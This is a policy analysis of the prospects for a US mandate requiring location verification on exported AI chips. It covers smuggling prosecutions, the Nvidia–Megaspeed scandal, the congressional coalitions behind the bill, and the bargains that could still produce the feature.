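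The Clipper chip is the closest precedent for how foreign customers might react. Companies feared that buyers abroad would avoid American products that gave the government access, and those buyers could get encryption elsewhere, some of it free. Foreign buyers of AI chips have fewer good alternatives while Nvidia remains ahead and supplies are tight. A location check would also reveal much less than a key that decrypts their conversations. Both differences make a boycott less likely, but buyers could gain good alternatives if Huawei or another foreign supplier catches up.

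The biggest difference from E911 is that a chip's location check has to work even when the person holding the chip is a smuggler trying to hide it. People who call 911 don't usually disguise their location, so E911's engineers had to overcome only buildings, hills and weak signals.

A failure rate that is acceptable for emergency calls may be too high for exported chips. The 1999 standard for network methods let 5% of calls fall outside the wider limit. If Commerce accepted the same rate for a million exported chips, 50,000 could fail without anyone breaking the rule. Failures for emergency calls would depend mostly on where callers happened to be, whereas smugglers would try to make sure their chips were among those that failed.

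Averages would cause a similar problem. Suppose 99% of Nvidia's exported chips pass a location check, but the failures include 300 of the 1,000 chips that one reseller in Thailand received. The overall figure would hide the cluster of failures that an investigator needs to see. The FCC addressed this problem for E911 by measuring accuracy in smaller areas. For AI chips, Commerce would have to go further and check the results for each buyer, then the individual chips that stopped responding.

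## Which events have changed political support?

Since January 2025, four events have drawn Washington's attention to American AI chips in China: the release of a strong Chinese AI model, a run of smuggling prosecutions, the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and a scandal that put Nvidia's chief executive out of his job for 11 days. The scandal probably helped the Chip Security Act most, because a committee chair whose approval the bill still needed endorsed it within a month. The earlier events made smuggling harder to deny, but there is little clear evidence that they advanced the bill.

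### Problems, solutions and politics

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when officials feel they must deal with a problem, specialists have already worked out a solution, and political conditions favor action, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. The solution often comes first, and its supporters may wait years for a problem to attach it to.

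An event can help create an opportunity for policy change, but Kingdon thought it rarely does so alone. It has more effect if it confirms what people already suspected, or if similar events happen close together.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a risk of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland also found that events have less effect where no organized group is ready to use them.

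The chip events fit this definition only loosely. A smuggled GPU does no visible damage, and prosecutors choose when to announce an indictment.

If one of these events affected political support, some change should have followed soon afterwards, such as new sponsors, a scheduled vote, a new position or new wording in the bill. Timing alone is weak evidence, because Congress acts so often that some action will follow any event. The evidence is weaker still if the change was already under way before the event.

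| Event | New sponsors | Scheduled vote | Changed position | Changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's release, January 2025 | The bill's first sponsors came forward in May | None | Commerce restricted the H20 in April, then reversed itself | No bill yet |
| Smuggling cases, August–December 2025 | Many, but the defense bill explains them at least as well | None | Nvidia found it harder to deny smuggling | None traceable to the cases |
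| Super Micro indictment, March 2026 | One between the committee vote and September | Committee vote a week later, probably already planned | None known | None traceable to the indictment |
| Nvidia affair, November–December 2026 | None known | None yet, but leaders reportedly agreed to put the bill in the defense bill | Senate Banking chair Tim Scott endorsed the bill | No sign of a stricter chip bill |

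### DeepSeek, January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models of the time. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors worried that AI developers might need fewer chips than expected.

DeepSeek's release of R1 did not clearly support any one policy. Opponents of export controls could say that the controls had failed, while supporters could say that DeepSeek would have done even better with more chips and might have used smuggled ones. DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China and could legally sell there until October 2023. A location check would not have flagged those chips, because they were allowed to be in China.

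Still, concern about DeepSeek plausibly helped Representative Bill Huizenga's bill attract its first cosponsors. In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek's app off government devices. In April, the House select committee on China, led by John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, published a report on the company and asked Nvidia for records of its sales in Asia. All four were among the seven original cosponsors when Huizenga introduced his bill in May.

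These members were already active on China, though, and most would probably have signed a chip-tracking bill without DeepSeek. It may have affected when they acted more than whether they did. The idea of location verification was also at least a year old by then, which fits Kingdon's view that solutions often exist before the problems they get attached to.

Any effect DeepSeek had on the executive branch was short-lived. The Commerce Department restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, when officials were still thinking about DeepSeek, but the administration agreed to license those sales three months later.

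### The prosecutions of 2025

Until 2025, most public evidence of large-scale chip smuggling came from press reports and researchers' estimates. The Justice Department then announced several cases, including these three:

- In August, prosecutors accused two people in California of shipping Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China.
- In November, they accused four people of sending about 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a Florida company that posed as a real estate business.
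- On December 8, they announced a Texas case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. One businessman had already pleaded guilty. Others had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

The indictments had their clearest effect on the argument over whether smuggling happened at all. Huang and Nvidia had denied any such smuggling until the department brought the indictments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). PBS News dates Huang's change of view to the Senate hearing of December 2026. These accounts could both be right, since Nvidia may have stopped denying the smuggling well before Huang admitted it.

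The prosecutions' effect on sponsors is harder to judge. Most of the House bill's cosponsors signed on between July and December 2025 and may have been responding to the prosecutions, but there are other plausible explanations. Huizenga was trying to get the bill into the defense bill in those same months, so he had a strong reason to recruit cosponsors. The administration had also just reversed its position on the H20, which annoyed members of both parties.

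Prosecutors announced the Texas case, the largest of the three, on December 8, too late to help the Chip Security Act that year. The final text of the 2025 defense bill, which left out the act, is dated the same day. Trump also said that day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the same chip that prosecutors said had been illegally exported in the Texas case.

Opponents of a mandate can also cite prosecutions as evidence that existing law works, though the numbers weaken that argument. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 2% of the roughly 310,000 that the estimates imply smugglers moved in 2025.

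### The Super Micro indictment

In the March 2026 indictment, prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men of taking part in a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of equipment, more than 15 times the value in the Texas case. Because the co-founder was a senior figure at a large American company, it was harder to blame smuggling on small traders whom nobody could be expected to watch. The alleged use of dummy servers to fool inspectors also gave supporters a reason to want a check built into the chip itself.

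The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after the indictment. Bloomberg Law wrote that the effort had "gained new urgency" from the indictment. Committee members probably did feel more urgency, but the indictment doesn't explain why the committee met.

By then the House bill was ten months old. The Semiconductor Industry Association had come out against it on March 3, more than two weeks before the indictment, which suggests the industry already expected it to advance. The administration had also given Huizenga technical help with a rewritten text. Committee staff would have struggled to do all that in a week, so the vote would most likely have happened in the spring even without the indictment.

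The indictment probably changed few votes on the Chip Security Act, which the committee approved unanimously in March. In January the same committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act, a more contentious bill, by 42–2, which suggests that most members were already willing to restrict China's access to chips.

The letter from Senator Tom Cotton and Huizenga to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is more likely to have been a direct response to the indictment. They sent it on March 20, the day after the indictment became public, and asked for technical measures against diversion. Commerce didn't act on the request.

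Cotton and Huizenga wanted to track chips, but other lawmakers focused on sales. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks urged Commerce that month to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licenses for China and carry out a full security review, The Straits Times reports. Kingdon's theory predicts this competition, because supporters of each solution try to attach it to whatever problem is in the news.

The House showed little urgency after the committee vote. Only one more member cosponsored the bill by early September, and party leaders did not give it a floor vote.

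### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

The November 2026 scandal began with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The US government suspects it of helping China obtain restricted ones. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) cites documents that show $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts. Because the figure covers contracts rather than deliveries, it doesn't show how many chips Megaspeed received or how many reached China.

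The most specific public allegation concerns Blackwell chips, which require a US license to ship to China. Bloomberg found that some had reached a Chinese data center with ties to Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

In early November, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang confirmed having had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang says he doesn't believe she is one. Investigators want to know whether the relationship affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed and whether it exposed the company to espionage.

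Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on November 12 and returned on November 23. Days before his return, the board's chair said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Trump lobbied between the chair's statement and Huang's return.

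On December 1, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned Huang behind closed doors for about 12 hours. AP (2026) reports that he insisted Nvidia had complied with export control laws and had not knowingly diverted chips to China, but often said he didn't know or couldn't recall. *'Willful blindness'* (Schifrin, 2026) reports that he also denied having a role in critical vetting procedures. Moolenaar said Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit", and Brian Mast, who chairs Foreign Affairs, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the risks.

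Two days later, Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. Huang planned to say in the opening statement that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China, and promised to find out what had happened (CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)). Under questioning, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China.

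Warren tried to steer the hearing away from Huang's private life. She said the main questions were how Huang had boosted Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security "and why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The second question makes the Commerce Department a target as well as Nvidia. Mollman and Feldman report that the committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

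### What the scandal changed

Senators had planned since July, before the scandal, to include the Chip Security Act in the defense bill negotiations, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Export controls were also already a party issue, as Roll Call had reported in September.

It did change how Congress treated Nvidia. On December 3, 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee while the company was working to keep a chip bill out of the defense bill. In June 2026, he declined to testify at a public hearing on AI, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). On December 3, 2026, he testified before the committee under oath for three hours on live television.

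At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his GAIN AI Act, and asked why Huang now seemed to support it (Faisal). Huang did not recall saying he supported it. Few senators would have wanted to be seen taking Nvidia's side that week.

The best evidence under the test is Scott's endorsement. Political Wire carried the news on the day of the hearing.

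But in the same weeks, negotiators were finishing the defense bill, so Scott had to take a position soon or let others decide. The November elections also meant that control of Congress would change in January, which gave Republicans a reason to pass their own version before then.

The 2025 defense bill offers a rough comparison. Scott also chaired the committee then and faced the same December deadline, but there was no scandal, and Congress left the Chip Security Act out. The act's text was also unfinished in 2025 and no committee had voted on it, so the scandal can't fully explain why the act was treated differently in 2026. The scandal probably turned a bill with decent prospects into one that leaders would have found awkward to drop.

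The administration responded at least as quickly, with measures that did not need Congress. Commerce issued its remote access rule on November 16 and blacklisted Megaspeed a week later, while White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out, two people told Reuters (The Korea Times). On November 30, Nvidia made location software compulsory for some foreign customers, which also did not need Congress.

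Trump's position on the bills has not visibly changed. In early November, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, predicted that the White House would face consequences if it sided with Nvidia against lawmakers, The Straits Times reports. Trump then backed Huang strongly but did not publicly oppose the bills. On November 29 he said he didn't want China to have Blackwell chips. That position is close to the aim of the AI Overwatch Act but does not address tracking.

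### Why a scandal about sales may favor bans

Much of the anger in November was about sales, although a smuggling scandal should build support for chip tracking. Nvidia had chosen Megaspeed as a customer, and the Commerce Department oversees Nvidia's exports. A senator who asks why anyone sold these chips to Megaspeed is more likely to want fewer sales, or more power for Congress over licenses, than new firmware.

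Warren and Banks's joint statement of November 9 fits this pattern. They urged Congress to pass "key bills like the AI Overwatch Act." The part that The Straits Times quotes does not mention the Chip Security Act. Faisal also treats the AI Overwatch Act as the centerpiece of the package. By December, that bill also addressed Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, another issue in the scandal. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, seems to have stayed as flexible as before.

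Scott's opening statement at the hearing listed three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in other countries, and remote access. Location verification mainly addresses smuggling. Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut", which is easier to promise with a ban than with location verification.

The facts of the Megaspeed case are still in dispute, so it is unclear how much a location check would have helped. If Blackwell chips reached a data center in China, a check could have exposed it, either because the chips responded too slowly for their approved site or because they stopped responding. If Chinese customers only used the chips remotely, their responses to the check would have looked normal.

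On the other hand, members of Congress now have less reason to accept Nvidia's word about where its chips are, and a signed reply from the chip is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Warren, who supports all three bills, told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so that officials can tell where it goes. That demand is simple enough for voters to understand, although an annual audit might satisfy the current bill.

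Tracking would still be necessary under a ban. If Congress bars sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, Chinese buyers who still want them will have to smuggle them or use them remotely. The political risk is that members treat the ban as the solution and lose interest in how to enforce it.

### Why attention fades

Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close. People may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail once and decide that action isn't worth more effort. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or the officials involved may change.

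Several of these apply to chip tracking. The remote access rule, the Megaspeed blacklisting and Nvidia's new policy each let someone claim that the problem is under control. When control changes in January, new committee chairs will take over and any bill that hasn't passed will expire. The act met a similar obstacle after the Super Micro indictment, when the defense bill that was supposed to include it stalled.

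The Nvidia affair may last longer than the earlier events. The Justice Department and Nvidia's board are still investigating, and Lutnick is due before the Senate on December 17. Javaid and Bond (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security*, expected a long series of investigations. Each new document or witness could put smuggling back in the headlines, and Kingdon thought such repetition made events more powerful.

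Investigations can also take the place of legislation. Issuing a subpoena is easier than passing a law, and members of Congress can say they should learn the facts before acting. PBS News reports that during the Senate hearing, Trump posted that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be left to his work if it found nothing important. If investigators clear Nvidia of lawbreaking, some members may conclude that no new law is needed, even though smuggling by Nvidia's customers would be just as much of a problem.

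Fading attention will matter even if the Chip Security Act passes this month. The Oil Pollution Act survived the loss of interest in the Exxon Valdez partly because Congress wrote the main equipment requirement into the law. New tankers needed double hulls, and older ships had to leave service on a schedule that ran to 2015. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act leaves the equivalent choice to the Commerce Department, which would publish its final rule about a year after the hearings. Many senators may have lost interest by then, while chipmakers will still be paying close attention.

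## What coalition or bargain could produce a mandate?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have most of the agreement they need in Congress and could have a law by the end of December 2026. The law alone would not put a governance feature in any chip, because Commerce could choose audits and attestations instead. A coalition that wants the feature also has to persuade Commerce or the White House to require it. If the defense bill fails, or Commerce picks the least demanding methods, four other routes remain.

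| Route | Who must agree | Who can block it | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end defense bill | Defense bill negotiators, party leaders, both chambers, the President | A leader who drops the provision; 41 senators; the President | Final text, possibly within days; this Congress ends January 3 |
| Separate bill in the next Congress | New committee chairs, a House majority, usually 60 senators, the President | Senators who oppose ending debate; a veto | January 3, when sponsors can reintroduce it |
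| Commerce rule | Commerce and the White House | Either of them | Lutnick's hearing on December 17; comments on the remote access rule close January 19 |
| Terms in export deals | Commerce, the seller, the buyer and often the buyer's government | Any of them | About mid-February, when some overseas data centers need licenses |
| Voluntary adoption, then law | Chipmakers, then Congress or Commerce | Chipmakers, or customers who switch suppliers | None announced |

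### The defense bill

The coalition for the three chip bills includes groups that rarely work together. In August, the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to demand that the final text include the bills, Semafor reported. Rocco had welcomed the same package in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose leader is a former Democratic congressman. The conservative groups are probably the more useful allies this month, since Republican leaders decide what stays in the text.

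Semafor, which described the bills as a package, also reported that the White House opposed them. The administration's best-known objection is to the AI Overwatch Act's limits on the president's licensing power, so its opposition may have little to do with tracking chips. But a negotiator could still trade away all three bills.

The defense bill itself is also a risk, since it passed the House in July by only 216–212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). If two Republicans had switched sides, the bill would have failed on a tie. Most Democrats voted no because of the Iran war. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on House Armed Services, said that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war".

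The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, the voter eligibility measure, but Senate Republican leaders have said they don't have the votes to pass it. Negotiators will probably have to take it out. They will also need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and the chip measures could help win them, since Senators Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren have been demanding votes on those measures. But a senator who objects to the war may not accept chip controls in exchange for a vote.

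The President can block a bill more easily when it reaches him near the end of a Congress. Lee reports that before the midterms Trump said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act. While Congress is in session, a bill becomes law without the President's signature after ten days, not counting Sundays. But this Congress ends on January 3, so if a defense bill reached Trump after about December 22, he could stop it by not signing it, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

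The only published forecast comes from Brendan Steinhauser, who put the odds that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass at up to 65%. His group, the Alliance for Secure AI, supports the measures, and he has some reason to sound confident because leaders are less likely to drop provisions that seem certain to pass. On the other hand, Marketplace published his estimate before the December 3 Senate hearing, so it probably doesn't reflect Banking chair Tim Scott's endorsement that day.

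The estimate implies a similar chance of passing for the Chip Security Act. If each of three measures had the same independent chance *p* of passing, the chance that at least two passed would be 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which equals 65% when *p* is about 60%. If they all passed or failed together, *p* would be 65%.

A more hopeful estimate starts with a 90% chance that the defense bill becomes law before January 3 and an 85% chance that the act stays in it, now that House and Senate leaders have reportedly agreed to include it. The act's chance of becoming law would then be about 77%. If Commerce then had an even chance of requiring pings for at least some exported chips, the chance of a feature mandate by this route would be about 38%. These inputs are guesses, and the GAIN AI Act dropped out at the same stage last year.

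### A new bill in January

Mollenkamp reported after the November 3 midterm elections that control of Congress will change hands in January. Under a Democratic majority, the senior Democrat on each committee would normally become its chair. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) names the current leaders of the two Armed Services committees. Two other committees handle export controls.

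| Committee | Chair in 2026 | In line under a Democratic majority |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Banking | Tim Scott | Elizabeth Warren |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast | Gregory Meeks |
| Senate Armed Services | Roger Wicker | Jack Reed |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers | Adam Smith |

The biggest change would be at the Senate Banking Committee, where Warren, a cosponsor of the bill, could schedule a vote within weeks. In the House, Democrat Bill Foster would be a natural choice to reintroduce the bill, since FDD Action (2026) lists him as its co-lead.

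Ending debate in the Senate would still probably take some Republican votes, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. A coalition could draw on some Republican anger. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, Senator John Cornyn and Representative Don Bacon both criticized the decision, as did Schumer, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. But a Republican who would vote to track smuggled chips might not vote to override Trump, especially if Democrats presented the bill as a rebuke.

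Starting again would also delay the final rule by about a year, because the mandate would probably have to go into the next defense bill. If the President signed that bill in December 2027 and it kept the act's one-year deadline, Commerce's final rule would be due in December 2028, weeks before a new president takes office. The new administration could drop it, as the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule. If the act passes this month, the final rule would be due in December 2027, leaving the current administration a year to implement it.

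### Commerce, export deals and Nvidia

A Commerce Department rule needs the fewest people to agree. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which were behind the November rule on remote access, could ask Commerce to add location verification when it revises that rule after comments close on January 19. They would need a reason to reopen the dispute, and operators in Southeast Asia might give them one by offering verification in exchange for easier licenses.

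Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify publicly on December 17 after a dispute over when and how he would appear, according to *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (Carter, 2026). Senators could ask him to commit to a trial of location checks on a set date. The promise wouldn't bind Commerce legally, but he would find it awkward to break while the committee is investigating his department.

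Export deals could produce the first compulsory location checks. Overseas data centers that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until about mid-February, 90 days after the November rule, to get a license. Their operators have little time to bargain and would probably accept location pings as a condition. The AI Overwatch Act could add pressure because it would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for certain other advanced chips, according to Faisal. A company that could show where its chips were would have an easier time persuading skeptical members. But these conditions would apply only to individual licenses, and Commerce could leave them out of the next one.

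*Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) describes Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies as part of a broader expansion of its compliance work. The requirement could lead to a law if competition from AMD made Nvidia want the same rule for both companies, or if the software exposed a large diversion of chips that Nvidia had missed.

### What each bargain would buy

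The sponsors have already given up the kill switch and accepted a choice of methods. Most of what they could still offer would have to come from the Commerce Department or Congress's control of spending.

| Bargain | Whom it could win | Whom it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Easier licensing for verified chips | Nvidia, foreign operators and their governments | Lawmakers who want fewer sales; US cloud companies that already have an exemption |
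| Public money | BIS, smaller resellers and operators | Members who object to subsidizing a rich industry |
| Liability protection | Chipmakers, server makers, cloud companies | Lawmakers investigating Nvidia; prosecutors |
| Choice of methods | US cloud companies, operators of isolated data centers | Supporters who want a check in every chip |
| Independent security testing | Security critics, trade associations, cautious buyers | Supporters in a hurry |
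| Delayed start | Chipmakers and BIS | Supporters worried about current smuggling |

Easier licensing is probably the only incentive valuable enough to change Nvidia's position. Suppose a Malaysian company has 10,000 GPUs on order and waits six months for a license. At $3 per GPU-hour, it could lose about $130 million in rental income. That is ten times the highest estimate of the whole system's annual landmark server costs, so the company should be glad to answer pings in exchange for an earlier license. Commerce could offer this through a license exception without waiting for Congress.

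A verified chip in Malaysia can still serve a customer in China, so Warren and the AI Overwatch Act's sponsors would probably oppose the exception unless operators also had to screen their customers. Some American cloud companies might also quietly oppose the exception, because it would take away the advantage the November rule gives them over foreign competitors in Malaysia.

Money would do little to persuade Nvidia, which could easily afford the servers itself. BIS is a better target for funding, because Congress could give it more enforcement money on condition that it runs a trial of pings. The money would have to come from a spending bill, because the defense bill authorizes programs but doesn't fund them.

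Liability protection would remove one reason companies have not to collect location data. Congress could exempt a company from penalties for a reseller's smuggling if the company runs an approved check and promptly reports unexplained failures. It would still be liable for false reports. The policy is sensible, but few senators will want to protect Nvidia from penalties while they are investigating it. A version for server makers and data center operators would be easier to pass.

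The choice of methods leaves room for a better compromise than the current text. Suppose the US cloud company with 20,000 GPUs in Johor is missing 300 of them. An inspector who picked 200 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰) of picking at least one missing GPU. The company could therefore keep its annual attestation and accept a short, unannounced visit, in which each selected GPU would have to return a signed reply so that dummies wouldn't pass. Rehman points to nuclear inspections as a model for such visits, though a foreign government might refuse to allow unannounced inspections.

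Independent testing would address the security critics' concerns more directly than adding promises to the bill. A laboratory could attack the firmware before any customer had to install it, then publish its findings. The Commerce Department already relies on outside laboratories for H200 sales. But the June schedule leaves only about three months between the proposed and final rules, so testing would have to start earlier, and Nvidia might not want to hand over the firmware.

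A delayed start is an easy concession to offer, but it would weaken the law. If smuggling continued at the rate that estimates imply for 2025, about 310,000 more chips would be smuggled during each extra year, though a check would not have stopped all of them. Rehman, who thinks the deadlines are already far too long, points out that they are only upper limits. A phased start would be a better offer. The law could require pings first for new chips going to resellers in high-risk countries, and later for everyone else.

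These measures don't have to pass as one package. The most promising combination is a license exception for foreign operators that accept pings and screen their customers, along with attestations and surprise visits for American operators. It would give Nvidia more sales and Commerce more information. It would lose the support of some of the lawmakers who are angriest about China, but that matters less if Commerce adopts it by rule.

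### Could a mandate go beyond location?

Usage reporting has the best practical case, because the November rule depends on how much computing power a data center provides to Chinese companies. But reports from the chip would help only where officials suspected that a cloud company's billing records were false, so Commerce is more likely to ask for those records first.

Limits on what a chip can do have much less support. The sponsors removed the study that could have led to them, and Foster's planned bill to license the operation of advanced GPUs would revive the argument about kill switches. A Democratic House might give the bill a hearing in 2027, but it has no announced Republican partner, and Trump would have strong reasons to veto it.

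The most ambitious use of chip governance features would be to verify an international agreement on AI. Yonadav Shavit described how this could work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would collect some chips and repeat parts of the calculation to check that the fingerprints matched the record. If a forbidden run used 1% of all registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The sample would miss unregistered chips, so governments would first need to know where the chips were. Location verification could help build that register, even if its sponsors don't intend it to.

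The US-China talks of autumn 2026 don't come close to such an agreement. In September, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

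A chip couldn't verify that last promise. It can record how much computation it did, and perhaps what kind of model it was running, but not whether an officer approved a strike. Shavit's method would be better suited to verifying a limit on the size of training runs, but neither government has proposed one.

Such a limit would also need checks on chips inside the United States, where the Chip Security Act doesn't apply and the Commerce Department has no clear power to require such checks. China would have to put comparable features in Huawei's chips and let outsiders test those chips, though in 2025 it treated even the idea of American tracking as a security threat.

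American politicians talk more openly about the dangers of AI than they did when Cotton introduced his bill. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, attacked technology leaders who warn that their own AI risks human extinction in his election-night victory speech, according to a caption published with Dille's article. The speech suggests that a senator can now raise the subject without losing a competitive state, though such criticism is far from support for a feature in chips.
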